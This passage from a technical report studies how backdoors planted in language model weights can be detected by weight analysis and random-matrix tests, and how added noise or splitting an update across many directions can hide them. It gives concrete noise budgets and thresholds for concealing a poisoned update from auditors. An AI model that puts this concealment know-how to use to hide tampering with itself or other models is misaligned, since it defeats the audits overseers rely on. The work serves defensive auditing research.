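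Oversized noise is enough for an auditor who only needs a reason to refuse the model. But as with the noisy copies in Choudhary and colleagues' theorem, its presence doesn't show whether it hides a targeted update, or what that update does. Only further testing or the publisher's explanation could resolve the auditor's suspicion.

Some publishers would have an innocent explanation for unusual weights. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that common compression methods can change weights in ways that imitate or obscure a backdoor. One version of Khilar's detector flagged 2 of 6 clean models because their training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling every weight difference to a common size removed those false alarms, but it also discards the size information that would expose oversized noise. An auditor should therefore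 record the original size before rescaling.

### Weaker signals in larger models

Most of these successes come from fairly small models. Reese and colleagues report on TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran to develop backdoor detectors. They conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models and when the auditor has a reference set of clean and backdoored models. On large, complex models its performance "degrades significantly", because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

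One TrojAI detector treats all of a model's weights as a single list of numbers and trains a logistic regression on the most informative ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* gives its results for six rounds of the competition. In a round on question-answering models, its AUC was 0.97 when it first subtracted a reference model and 0.90 when it did not. It reached 0.96 on one set of object-detection models but only 0.52 on a later set, where the best competing method reached 0.93, so size is not the only thing that can make it fail. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a classifier of this kind. Khilar cites that paper's observation that models with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to resist weight analysis.

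Lelle's experiments show one way the signal can disappear. The adapters turned Qwen models into classifiers that label a user's prompt as harmless or as an attempt to hijack the model. In the poisoned versions, a particular phrase made the classifier label any prompt as harmless. Lelle measured the typical size of an entry of the update in each of the model's 196 adapted matrices, then took the standard deviation of those 196 sizes. The table gives this standard deviation in units of 10⁻⁵.

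| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters, range | 10.24 to 10.52 (4 adapters) | 5.78 to 6.32 (4 adapters) |
| Poisoned adapters, range | 10.62 to 11.19 (30 adapters) | 5.73 to 6.42 (19 adapters) |
| Average shift due to poisoning | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, the clean and poisoned groups don't overlap, though the gap between them is only about 1% of the statistic's value. At 7 billion, the clean range lies entirely inside the poisoned one. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and none had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model. Yet with 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked more often at 7 billion parameters, on 96% of triggered prompts compared with 31% at 1.5 billion.

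The noise that hid the poisoning here came from ordinary training. In these experiments, each run's random seed set the adapter's initial values, the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples. At 7 billion parameters, adapters with the same seed differed by at most 0.27 across all levels of poisoning, while adapters with the same level of poisoning differed by up to 0.64 between seeds. An auditor with a clean adapter from the same seed could cancel much of the variation between seeds, but an outsider can seldom train one. The same limit applies to Pallakonda and colleagues' benign twins.

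Thresholds also depend on the details of the fine-tune. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the threshold that worked for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 one. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this statistic's AUC fell to 0.56, while four others separated the adapters perfectly. But that test used only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A meaningless statistic would perfectly separate groups that small by chance about one time in ten, so a few perfect scores among 19 candidate statistics are weak evidence.

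Lelle's result covers only one task and two sizes of one model family, with four clean adapters at each size. The statistics that failed summarize a whole adapter, for example by its average size or concentration, and do not record which directions the update uses. Measures of concentration performed close to chance even on Lelle's smaller model, contrary to what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found on their model.

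A test that looks for aligned directions should, if anything, work better on a larger model. When the update and the noise keep the same relative size, the lead of an aligned update over the noise edge grows with the square root of the matrix's width. The increase in width from 1,536 to 3,584 between Lelle's two models would therefore improve the lead by a factor of about 1.5. But the relative size may not stay the same. Typical changes per weight were smaller in the larger model, and Lelle suggests that it may need less adjustment because it already represents the task well. If updates shrink faster than the advantage from width grows, concealment would be easier in larger models. TrojAI's results can't be used to determine this for today's largest models, because the programme did not evaluate language models with more than 7 billion parameters.

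## How much noise a model and its new behaviour can bear

In a matrix W with 4,096 rows, noise must have more than 3.2% of W's norm to raise the noise edge above a rank-one update with 0.1% of that norm. Whether a model can tolerate this depends on how fast its capability falls as the noise grows. Much of the evidence comes from work on model compression, because rounding weights to fewer digits also adds a small error to every weight.

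### The linearity theorem

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, relate such errors to perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. For each weight matrix W_l with altered version Ŵ_l, they define the relative error t_l by

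$$t_l^2 = \frac{\mathbb E\,\|\hat W_l - W_l\|^2}{\|W_l\|^2}.$$

The theorem says that for small errors

$$\mathbb E\,[\mathrm{PPL}(\hat W)] \approx \mathrm{PPL}(W) + \sum_l \alpha_l\, t_l^2.$$

The constant α_l measures how sensitive the model is to errors in matrix l, regardless of their cause. The degradation in the model's performance is linear in t², so doubling the noise quadruples it.

The proof expands perplexity around the trained weights and keeps the terms up to second order. It makes three assumptions:

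- The trained weights are at a local minimum of perplexity, so the first-order term vanishes.
- Perplexity is smooth near those weights.
- The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is close to diagonal after rescaling by the size of the weights, with a single value for each weight matrix.

The first assumption is unnecessary when the errors average to zero, as Malinovskii and colleagues point out. For isotropic noise, the third is unnecessary too. The noise entries are independent, so every second-order term that multiplies two different entries averages to zero. If H_l is the block of the Hessian for matrix l and σ_l is the noise level there, the expected rise in perplexity is

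$$\tfrac12 \sum_l \sigma_l^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_l), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_l = \frac{\|W_l\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_l)}{2\,m_l n_l},$$

where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries. This shortcut fails for structured noise, and noise shaped to spare the sensitive directions could cost much less.

To measure the constants, Malinovskii and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one matrix at a time, at 15 levels, and fitted a straight line to the rise in perplexity against t². They then predicted the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B after rounding all its matrices at once. The predictions were close to the measured values above about 3 bits per weight but diverged below that.

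*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), a review of 200 works, lists the theorem's limits. The theorem leaves out interactions between layers, treats each layer as equally sensitive in every direction, and covers only errors in the weights. It also holds only for small errors, and Jokar warns that under aggressive rounding, ranking methods by the error in a single layer may give the opposite order to ranking them by the whole model's perplexity. The direct evidence for the Hessian assumption is thin, since Malinovskii and colleagues checked it on a 125-million-parameter model, at most 1,800 parameters at a time. For isotropic noise, though, only the restriction to small errors matters much, because averaging over the noise removes the interactions and the differences between directions.

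### Rounding error as a yardstick

Rounding weights to bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which developers often publish them, causes an error of about 0.15% of the norm of W. With float16, which is more precise, the error is about 0.02%. With 8 bits per weight, t is between 0.6% and 1%, depending on how the permitted values are spaced.

Malinovskii and colleagues report both the error from rounding weights to fewer bits and its consequences. Their method, HIGGS, applies a random rotation to small groups of weights before rounding them. The rotated weights are approximately Gaussian, so t² is the average squared error of rounding a standard normal variable to the permitted values. With the best choice of 16 values, that error is 0.0095, which makes t about 9.7%. The rotation also spreads the error over many weights, so the error should act much like isotropic noise of the same size.

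The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with t calculated this way. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and the last column averages five other benchmarks.

| Bits per weight | Approximate t | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | Five other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | reference | 5.607 | 65.35 | 69.31 |
| 4.26 | 8.3% | 5.978 | 63.47 | 68.60 |
| 4.02 | 9.7% | 6.142 | 61.74 | 67.28 |
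| 3.25 | 14% | 7.110 | 57.56 | 65.28 |

If t is the same in every matrix, the 4.02-bit result implies a combined constant of 0.535/0.0095, or about 56, and the 4.26-bit result gives 54. With a constant of this size, the 3.25-bit model should have a perplexity of about 6.8. Its measured perplexity is 7.1, so the increase in perplexity is already growing faster than t².

By this constant, the noise added to hide an update would raise perplexity by about 0.006 at 1% noise and about 0.06 at 3.2%. In a square matrix, however, the spectral detection threshold is only half the noise edge, so hiding the 0.1% update from a singular value decomposition takes noise of about 6.4%. That would raise perplexity by 0.23, less than half the increase from rounding to 4 bits.

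Benchmark scores lead to a similar estimate. If MMLU accuracy also falls in proportion to t², someone willing to lose one point can add 5% to 6% noise. That would hide a rank-one update of up to about 0.08% or 0.09% of the norm of W. Khilar's entire clean fine-tunes were about that size, although those models were small, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a model can tolerate enough noise to hide a single direction nearly as strong as a whole fine-tune, and more than enough to hide one that is only a modest part of it.

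Smaller models tolerate less noise. Rounding to 4.02 bits with the same method raised perplexity by 9.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 10.3% for one with 3 billion parameters and 17.6% for one with 1 billion. The smallest model's MMLU score fell from 32.04% to 26.37%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

The 4-bit models that many developers now release are weaker evidence of noise tolerance than they seem. According to Jokar, the large mixture-of-experts models released with 4-bit weights in 2025 and 2026 keep sensitive matrices at higher precision, and some were trained with rounding. A model trained this way may tolerate more rounding error than one rounded only after training.

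### Measurements with Gaussian noise

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, added noise directly to every weight of the Pythia language models, an older family that comes in many sizes and with saved copies from different stages of training. They tried absolute noise, which had the same σ for every weight, and relative noise, which was proportional to each weight's size, so that its σ equals t. For each model, they recorded the critical σ at which the loss had risen by 0.5.

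That allowance is generous because it multiplies perplexity by 1.65, whereas rounding Llama 3.1 8B to 4.02 bits raised its loss by only 0.09. A model at the critical σ has therefore degraded much more than most users would accept.

For relative noise, the critical σ mostly fell as a model's estimated complexity rose. This estimate, called the local learning coefficient, is larger when fewer nearby settings of the weights give almost the same loss. It generally increased over training, so models tended to tolerate less relative noise the longer they trained. A noise level that one model tolerates may therefore be too high for another of the same size that has trained for longer. The pattern was less regular for absolute noise, which Urdshals and colleagues suggest is probably because the weights change size during training. The curves had a similar shape at other loss tolerances.

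Loss is an average over ordinary text, but users care more about whether the model still answers correctly. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and tested them on MMLU, school mathematics, programming, and refusal of harmful requests. Each score stayed almost constant up to a certain noise level, then collapsed. They call the flat region a basin. Larger models had wider basins, while the scores of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters declined gradually.

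This is compatible with the linearity theorem. When Chen and colleagues used benchmarks based on the probabilities a model assigns to answers, the curves were smooth, with no flat region. Small changes in probability often leave the chosen answer the same. Chen and colleagues argue that this is only part of the explanation, because inside the basin the models often reworded their reasoning and still reached the correct answer.

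The basins also differed by skill. In Llama and Qwen, the basin for refusals was about as wide as the one for basic language ability, but the basin for programming was narrower. In the Mistral model, the basin for refusals was much narrower. A hider who tested the model only on a general exam could miss damage to programming that an auditor might notice.

For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues also tested many random directions at σ = 0.01. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of all directions leave the refusal score unchanged. If a typical weight in that model is about 0.02, this noise has a t of 50%, about five times the error of 4-bit rounding. Given the rounding results, it would be surprising if that much noise left the refusal score unchanged, and a good refusal score alone doesn't show that the rest of the model still works well.

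Values of σ are hard to compare between models in any case. For each of five image classifiers, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the smallest of eight noise levels that lowered accuracy by at least ten points. That level was 0.001 for ResNet-50 and 0.02 for another classifier. The collapse was also abrupt. ResNet-50 dropped from 81.20% to 31.68% at σ = 0.001, although half that noise had lowered its accuracy by less than ten points. These are single runs on vision models, but they are a good reason to express a noise budget as t.

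The amount of noise a model can tolerate depends on its training as well as its size. Chen and colleagues found that training for robustness to Gaussian noise can widen the basins. An auditor therefore can't rule out heavy noise just because it would ruin an ordinary model of the same size.

### Whether the behaviour survives the noise

A model that still passes its exams may have lost the targeted behaviour. One layer is enough to see why the behaviour could be surprisingly robust. On an input x, a single component of the update adds

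$$s\,\|x\|\cos(v,x)\,u$$

to the layer's output, where cos(v, x) is the cosine of the angle between v and x. The amount that isotropic noise writes along u is

$$u^\top N x = \sum_{i,j} u_i N_{ij} x_j.$$

This is a sum of independent terms, and its variance is σ² times the sum of all u_i² x_j², which equals σ²‖x‖² because u has length one. The standard deviation is therefore σ‖x‖. Dividing the update's contribution by it gives the output ratio along u,

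$$\frac{s\cos(v,x)}{\sigma}.$$

Unlike the earlier output ratio, this one includes only the noise along u, so it is the relevant one if later layers respond mainly to that direction.

If the update is spread evenly over the entries of the matrix, each has size s/√(mn), so the entry ratio is s/(σ√(mn)). The ratio along u is √(mn) cos(v, x) times as large. At the spectral detection threshold of a square matrix with 4,096 rows, s is 64σ, and each entry of the update is 64 times smaller than the noise. The update's contribution along u is 6.4 times the noise's standard deviation for an input with a cosine of 0.1, and 64 times for an input along v. So the decomposition can miss an update that clearly affects the layer's output.

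The asymmetry arises because the trigger produces an input that overlaps with v and the later layers already respond to u, whereas the auditor does not know these directions and has to search all possible ones.

The new behaviour may survive more noise than the model's general ability does. With noise of 10%, about as much as 4-bit rounding adds, a rank-one update of 0.1% has s = 41σ. An input with a cosine of 0.1 still gives a ratio of 4.1.

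This calculation also suggests that false firing is unlikely. At the detection threshold, the update and the noise each add only about σ‖x‖ along u for an unrelated input, whose cosine with v is typically about 1/64. The noise would have to be more than six times its usual size to match the effect of a triggered input with a cosine of 0.1.

Experiments support parts of this argument. Chen and colleagues took the weight changes made by several fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and rescaled each to the norm of the random noise. One change came from just ten steps of training on harmful requests. Moving the weights in that direction made refusals collapse quickly, whereas random noise of the same norm affected them far less. Mathematics, programming and general knowledge declined about as slowly as under random noise. The wide refusal basins in Llama and Qwen also suggest that a behaviour installed by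 fine-tuning can survive as much noise as the model's basic abilities, although the narrow one in Mistral shows that this isn't guaranteed.

Refusal is a broad behaviour that developers train deliberately, whereas a backdoor may depend on a single phrase. Choudhary and colleagues' planted triggers worked in noisy image classifiers, but only the final layers contained noise. Sun and colleagues tested how noise affects the accuracy of the detector PEFTGuard. A direct test would add noise to all the weights of a backdoored language model and record, at each noise level, how often the backdoor fires with and without its trigger.

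### What the one-layer calculation leaves out

Noise accumulates through the network. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses a network of two weight matrices with noise in both. Without any nonlinearity between them, the output is

$$(W_2+N_2)(W_1+N_1)x = W_2W_1x + W_2N_1x + N_2W_1x + N_2N_1x.$$

The second layer passes on the error caused by noise in the first layer and adds its own. If layers neither amplify nor dampen these errors, the squares of their lengths roughly add up. After 64 matrices with 6.4% noise each, the accumulated error would be about half as long as the signal.

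Such an error might still have little effect on the trigger. If it spreads evenly over 4,096 directions, its component along v is only about 0.8% of the signal's length. For an input whose cosine with v is 0.1, that would change the overlap by about 8%. Real layers may not spread the error so evenly. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), which studies random bit errors in stored weights, models cases in which errors shrink with depth, add up roughly linearly or grow.

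A language model is also not a simple chain, because each block adds its output to a running total that carries earlier signals forward. In the rounding experiments, Malinovskii and colleagues measured each matrix's constant separately, and the sum still predicted the perplexity on ordinary text when every matrix contained errors. At these noise levels, the damage mostly adds up rather than compounding. Whether the same is true of a hidden behaviour depends on separate constants, because the layers that matter for a trigger may be more or less sensitive than those that matter for average text.

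Activations also matter, because a few of their coordinates can be very large. Jokar examined the inputs to one attention matrix of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, over 3,072 tokens and found that a single direction accounted for a quarter of their total squared length. With isotropic weight noise, the noise in the output depends on the whole length of x, so a large coordinate increases it, but that coordinate strengthens the update's effect only if v also points in that direction.

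The effect is small if one direction holds a quarter of the squared length, because the cosine with a v perpendicular to it can still reach 0.87. If one direction held 99%, the cosine could be at most 0.1. An update along such a dominant direction would act on nearly every input, so it would be hard to keep a backdoor inactive without its trigger.

The calculation also assumes that one component carries the behaviour. Suppose 256 equally strong components share it, each exactly at the detection threshold, and x has a total overlap of 0.1 with their input directions, spread evenly. The overlap with each v is 0.1/16, so each component writes 0.4 times the noise along its own u, but together they write 6.4 times the noise along their combined direction. A later layer would receive a clear signal if it responds to the combination, but mostly noise if it uses each component separately.

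## When a low-rank update stands out from random noise

An auditor who decomposes the weight difference Y has to know which singular values noise alone would produce. Random-matrix theory, the study of large matrices with random entries, precisely predicts these values for isotropic noise.

A 4,096 × 4,096 base matrix W with a root-mean-square entry of 0.02 has a norm of 81.9. Noise with 5% of that norm has a standard deviation σ of 0.001 per entry. A rank-one update with 0.1% of W's norm has a norm of 0.082. If the update is spread evenly, each of its entries has a magnitude of 0.00002, which is one-fiftieth of σ.

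### The spectrum of pure noise

The singular values of a noise matrix are random, but in a large matrix their histogram hardly changes from one draw to the next. It follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. For an m × n matrix N of independent entries with standard deviation σ, let p be the smaller of m and n, and let

$$y_- = \sigma\,|\sqrt m - \sqrt n|, \qquad y_+ = \sigma(\sqrt m + \sqrt n).$$

The density of singular values at a value y between these limits is

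$$f(y) = \frac{\sqrt{(y_+^2 - y^2)(y^2 - y_-^2)}}{\pi \sigma^2 p\, y},$$

and outside them it is zero. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, state the law for one fixed noise level, and rescaling gives this form. For a square matrix the curve is a quarter circle that starts at 0 and ends at 2σ√n, which is 0.128 in the example.

The upper limit y₊ is the noise edge. The noise matrix maps a random unit vector to a vector of length about σ√m. The singular value decomposition instead finds the unit vector that the noise amplifies most, and choosing it from n dimensions adds another σ√n to that length.

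An auditor who does not know σ can estimate it from the median singular value, which is about 0.81σ√n for an n × n noise matrix, or 0.052 here. This works because a low-rank update barely changes the median.

The largest singular value of noise does not fall exactly on the edge. Its small deviations follow the Tracy–Widom law, a lopsided bell curve with a mean of −1.21 and a standard deviation of 1.27. The scaling that Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, quote for covariance matrices implies that for a square matrix

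$$y_1 \approx \sigma\left(2\sqrt n + \frac{T}{2^{2/3}\, n^{1/6}}\right),$$

where T is a draw from the Tracy–Widom law. In the example, the standard deviation of y₁ is only about 0.0002, and 95% of pure noise matrices have a largest singular value below 0.1282. An auditor can therefore set the alarm very close to the edge.

A singular value beyond the edge shows that Y is not independent noise of equal variance, but the cause could be either an aligned direction or a single enormous entry. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) separate these causes by shuffling the entries of a weight matrix, fitting the Marchenko–Pastur law to the result, and counting the singular values that still lie beyond the edge by more than a Tracy–Widom margin. Shuffling destroys any alignment but keeps every entry, so an outlier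 that survives must come from the entries themselves, for instance a few very large ones. In their experiments, small networks developed such outliers when training continued for so long that test accuracy fell again. Prakash and Martin shuffled whole weight matrices, but an auditor could do the same to Y. If the top singular value drops back to the edge after shuffling, the arrangement of the entries had produced it.

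### The point at which one direction separates

Adding a rank-one update to the noise does not always change the largest singular value. In *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I*, Perry, Wein and colleagues (2018) trace this discovery to Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who showed in 2005 that a planted direction in a covariance matrix has no effect on the top eigenvalue until its strength passes a critical value. Others later found the same transition in many kinds of random matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi proved it for the case that matters here, a rectangular matrix of noise plus a fixed number of components.

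For a component with singular value s, the critical value is

$$s^* = \sigma (mn)^{1/4}.$$

This is the spectral detection threshold. If s is at most s\*, the top singular value of Y tends to the noise edge as the matrix grows, exactly as it would without the update. If s is larger than s\*, a separate singular value appears at

$$y = \frac{\sqrt{(s^2 + \sigma^2 m)(s^2 + \sigma^2 n)}}{s}.$$

In a square matrix the threshold is σ√n, half the noise edge, because the noise adds to the component's strength. In the example, multiplying Y by v gives su plus a noise vector of length σ√m. The two are nearly perpendicular, so the result has length √(s² + σ²m) = 0.104, which is already more than s. The decomposition also tilts v slightly towards inputs that the noise amplifies, which raises the singular value to 0.132.

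The directions that the auditor recovers, û and v̂, are also tilted away from the true ones. Above the threshold, their squared overlaps tend to

$$(\hat u \cdot u)^2 = \frac{s^4 - \sigma^4 mn}{s^2(s^2 + \sigma^2 m)}, \qquad (\hat v \cdot v)^2 = \frac{s^4 - \sigma^4 mn}{s^2(s^2 + \sigma^2 n)}.$$

Both are zero at the threshold and approach 1 as s grows. For a square matrix, both simplify to 1 − (s\*/s)². Below the threshold, the top singular directions of Y are no more aligned with the update than random directions would be.

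The table applies these formulas to the example, first with the whole update in one direction and then with the same norm divided equally among 16 directions.

| | 5% noise | 1% noise |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Spectral detection threshold | 0.064 | 0.0128 |
| Noise edge | 0.128 | 0.0256 |
| Rank one, s = 0.082: top value of Y | 0.132 | 0.084 |
| Rank one: squared overlap | 0.39 | 0.98 |
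| Rank 16, s = 0.0205 each: top values of Y | at the edge | 0.0285 |
| Rank 16: squared overlap | 0 | 0.61 |

With 5% noise, the rank-one update is plainly visible even though each of its entries is a fiftieth the size of the noise. The top value is only 3% above the edge, but that gap is about 20 times the Tracy–Widom standard deviation. The position of the separated value also varies, by an amount of order σ according to Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. Its standard deviation in this example is about 0.0006, still small compared with the gap of 0.004.

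The same update spread over 16 directions leaves no trace in the top singular values at 5% noise, but it shows up at 1%. Even then, the auditor can't tell the 16 directions apart, because they have equal strength and a recovered direction can mix them in any proportion. The overlap of 0.61 therefore measures how much of a recovered direction lies in the space that the 16 true ones span.

Many matrices in a language model are rectangular, for example with 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. With the same typical entry, the same 5% noise, and a rank-one update that again has 0.1% of W's norm, the threshold is 0.088, the edge is 0.184 and the separated value is 0.211. The separated value is therefore 15% above the edge instead of 3%. The auditor also recovers u more accurately than v, with squared overlaps of 0.76 and 0.55, because u has fewer coordinates to estimate.

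### Detecting a component and reconstructing it

An auditor who finds a separated component may want to rebuild the update from it, perhaps to study it or subtract it from the suspect model. Rebuilding the update takes a stronger signal than detecting it. In *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, Gavish and Donoho (2013) asked which singular values to keep to minimize the reconstruction's squared error.

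The rule follows from the formulas above. Leaving the component out costs an error of s². Keeping it, with its observed value y and its tilted directions, costs

$$y^2 + s^2 - 2ys\,(\hat u \cdot u)(\hat v \cdot v).$$

Keeping it is better only if y is less than 2s times the product of the two overlaps. In a square matrix, this happens when s exceeds √3 times the detection threshold, at which point the observed value is

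$$y = \frac{4}{\sqrt 3}\,\sigma\sqrt n \approx 2.309\,\sigma\sqrt n.$$

The auditor should therefore keep the singular values above this cut and set the rest to zero. If σ is unknown, 2.858 times the median singular value gives the same cut. For a rectangular matrix with a ratio β of shorter to longer side, the cut is σ times the square root of the longer side times

$$\sqrt{2(\beta+1) + \frac{8\beta}{\beta + 1 + \sqrt{\beta^2 + 14\beta + 1}}}.$$

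Gavish and Donoho prove that no other cut-off does better for large matrices with a few components, however strong those components are. The rule's worst-case squared error is 3nσ² per component, compared with 5nσ² for keeping exactly the true number of components. In their simulations, the rule already helped with matrices of about 20 rows.

In the example with 5% noise, the cutoff is 0.148, so the rule discards the rank-one component at 0.132. Keeping it would give a reconstruction with more than twice the squared error of assuming no update. The rule also discards the 16 components at 1% noise and the one in the rectangular matrix, which at 0.211 is just below its cutoff of 0.215. An auditor who used this rule as a detection test would miss all three updates, although each is well outside the range of pure noise.

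A component that is too noisy to reconstruct can still be useful for monitoring. A squared overlap of 0.39 means that û and u have a cosine of 0.62, about 40 times the cosine that a random direction typically has with u. If the update writes a strong signal along u, a monitor like Zhong and Raghunathan's that used û instead of u would register 62% of it.

### What the threshold means for a noise budget

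The norm of isotropic noise is about σ√(mn), so noise with a fraction t of W's norm has σ = t‖W‖/√(mn). Substituting this into the threshold shows that the noise hides a component from the top singular value only if

$$\frac{s}{\|W\|} < \frac{t}{(mn)^{1/4}}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is t/64, so a noise budget of 5% can hide a single component whose norm is up to 0.078% of W's. In a square matrix with 16,384 rows, the limit for the same budget would be half that percentage.

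This seems to say that concealment becomes harder as models become wider, and it does if updates keep the same share of W's norm. What a layer does with an input depends on gains, however, and the typical gain of W is its root-mean-square singular value. For a square matrix that is ‖W‖/√n, or 1.28 in the example, and the condition becomes

$$s < t \cdot \frac{\|W\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

So the noise hides a component whose gain is below a fraction t of W's typical gain, whatever W's width. If a behaviour needs a component with a certain gain relative to the rest of the layer, a wider matrix doesn't make that component easier for the auditor to detect with this test.

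The condition also means that a hidden component changes the layer's output by less than a fraction t of the output's usual length, even on an input that matches v exactly. But an ordinary output typically has only 1/√n of its length along u, or 1.6% in the example, so a hidden contribution of 5% could be 3.2 times as large as the usual signal in that direction. This ratio, t√n, grows with width, so a hidden component may have a larger effect in a wider layer if later layers respond specifically to u.

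Spreading the update over more components also helps hide it. If R components share the norm equally, the noise can hide a total norm √R times as large. At 5% noise, splitting the 0.1% update into two equal components brings it below the threshold, and 16 components could together have 0.31% of W's norm and stay hidden. The formulas assume that R is small compared with the size of the matrix. An update spread over many hundreds of components changes the shape of the whole histogram.

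### Better tests for a single weak component

The largest singular value summarizes Y's 16.8 million entries in one number, so an auditor might look for weaker components with a test that uses more of the matrix. The best possible test uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of Y with an update divided by its density without one. If the auditor knows nothing about u and v, the density with an update is averaged over all their possible directions.

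Perry and colleagues show how to bound the power of every test at once. Under pure noise, the average square of the likelihood ratio is

$$\mathbb E \exp\left(\frac{s^2 (u\cdot u')(v\cdot v')}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where (u, v) and (u′, v′) are two independent random choices of the directions. The dot product of two random directions in m dimensions is typically about 1/√m in size, and in n dimensions about 1/√n. The exponent is therefore typically about ρ² in size, where ρ = s/s\* is the component's strength relative to the threshold. For a large matrix, the average works out at

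$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^4}},$$

which is finite below the threshold and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. While it stays finite, no test can bring both its false alarms and its misses down to zero, no matter how long it runs. The threshold of the singular value decomposition is thus also the limit for certain detection by any method, as long as the directions are random and the noise is Gaussian.

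Perry and colleagues work with symmetric and covariance matrices. El Alaoui and Jordan (2018), in *Detection limits in the high-dimensional spiked rectangular model*, prove a corresponding result for rectangular matrices. Their result covers the whole range up to the threshold when the update's entries all have the same size and random signs, and part of that range for other updates with random bounded coefficients. They also calculate the error rates of the best possible test. At 90% of the threshold, it gives false alarms on 36% of clean matrices and misses 36% of updates. At half the threshold, both rates are 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

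Partial detection is possible below the threshold, and Onatski and colleagues consider the term "impossibility threshold", which other researchers had used, too pessimistic. They treat the columns of the matrix as samples that have extra variance in one unknown direction. If the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of clean matrices and knows σ, the best test based on the singular values detects the component with probability

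$$1 - \Phi\left(1.645 - \sqrt{-\tfrac12 \ln(1-\rho^4)}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If σ is unknown, ln(1 − ρ⁴) + ρ⁴ replaces the logarithm.

| s as a share of the threshold | Detection rate, σ known | Detection rate, σ unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 5% |
| 75% | 11% | 7% |
| 90% | 18% | 12% |
| 99% | 35% | 28% |

A test based only on the largest singular value would detect the update 5% of the time in every row, the same as its false-alarm rate. The other tests gain a little power from slight shifts in the whole histogram. With known σ, the formula gives a detection rate of 50% only when s is 99.9% of the threshold, and in a matrix of realistic size the transition is too gradual for that 0.1% difference to mean much. For a single random direction in Gaussian noise, the threshold is therefore a good guide to what an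 auditor can find.

Perry and colleagues show that when most coordinates of the planted direction are zero, other tests can sometimes succeed below the spectral threshold, depending on how sparse the direction is. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* (2018) also notes that detection with certainty is possible there for some sparse components. Suppose s is 0.05, below the threshold of 0.064, and the update changes only a block of five rows and five columns. Each of the 25 entries is then 0.01, ten times σ, while the largest of 16.8 million noise entries is only about 5.4σ, so the auditor would find the block by sorting the entries by size. With more non-zero coordinates, the entries become too small to stand out from the noise, and the only known tests that still work may take far too long, for the same reasons that sparse PCA is presumed to be hard. *Optimality and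 Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (2016) reports other problems, without sparsity, in which slow procedures succeed below the threshold and no known fast one does.

Non-Gaussian noise gives the auditor another advantage. For symmetric matrices with such noise, Perry and colleagues prove under mild conditions that transforming each entry before the decomposition always lowers the threshold. No such transformation helps with Gaussian noise. The right transformation depends on the noise distribution, which the auditor can estimate from the histogram of Y because nearly all of each entry is noise. Laplace noise, for example, has a sharper peak at zero than Gaussian noise, so a small shift changes the sign of more entries. Replacing each entry of Y with its sign, +1 or −1, therefore lowers the threshold by a factor of √2, from 0.064 to 0.045 in the example.

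### Total energy and several weak components

The simplest test below the threshold ignores directions altogether and adds up the squares of all entries. This total energy has an expected value of σ²mn for noise alone, and the update raises it by ‖D‖². The random variation of the total has a standard deviation of σ²√(2mn), so the update shifts the result by

$$\frac{\|D\|^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2mn}}$$

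standard deviations. In the example with 5% noise, the shift is 1.16 and the test detects the update 31% of the time, again with false alarms on 5% of clean matrices. Spreading the update over more directions doesn't help the hider here, because the total depends only on the norm of D. For components well below the threshold, the energy test is also almost as powerful as the best test with known σ.

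It works only if the auditor knows σ in advance and extremely accurately. The update in the example raises the total energy by 0.04%, and overestimating σ by 0.02% would cancel that increase. Only the hider, who chose σ, knows its value. Estimating σ from Y doesn't help, because the estimate would include the update's energy. The auditor could estimate σ from other matrices only if the hider used the same noise level in all of them.

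Without knowing σ, the auditor has to rely on the shape of the histogram. A test by the statistician John compares the squared singular values with their average and indicates an update when they are more unequal than noise of any strength would make them. In *Signal Detection in High Dimension*, Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2012) calculate the power of this test and of the best possible tests when there are several components. R components of equal strength shift John's statistic by Rρ⁴/2 standard deviations, so many components can be detectable together even when each is too weak to detect alone.

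The next table applies their formulas to the update whose norm is 0.1% of W's, spread over 16 directions. Once the noise's norm exceeds 1.6% of W's, these directions can no longer be detected from the largest singular value. All detection rates are for tests that falsely flag 5% of clean matrices.

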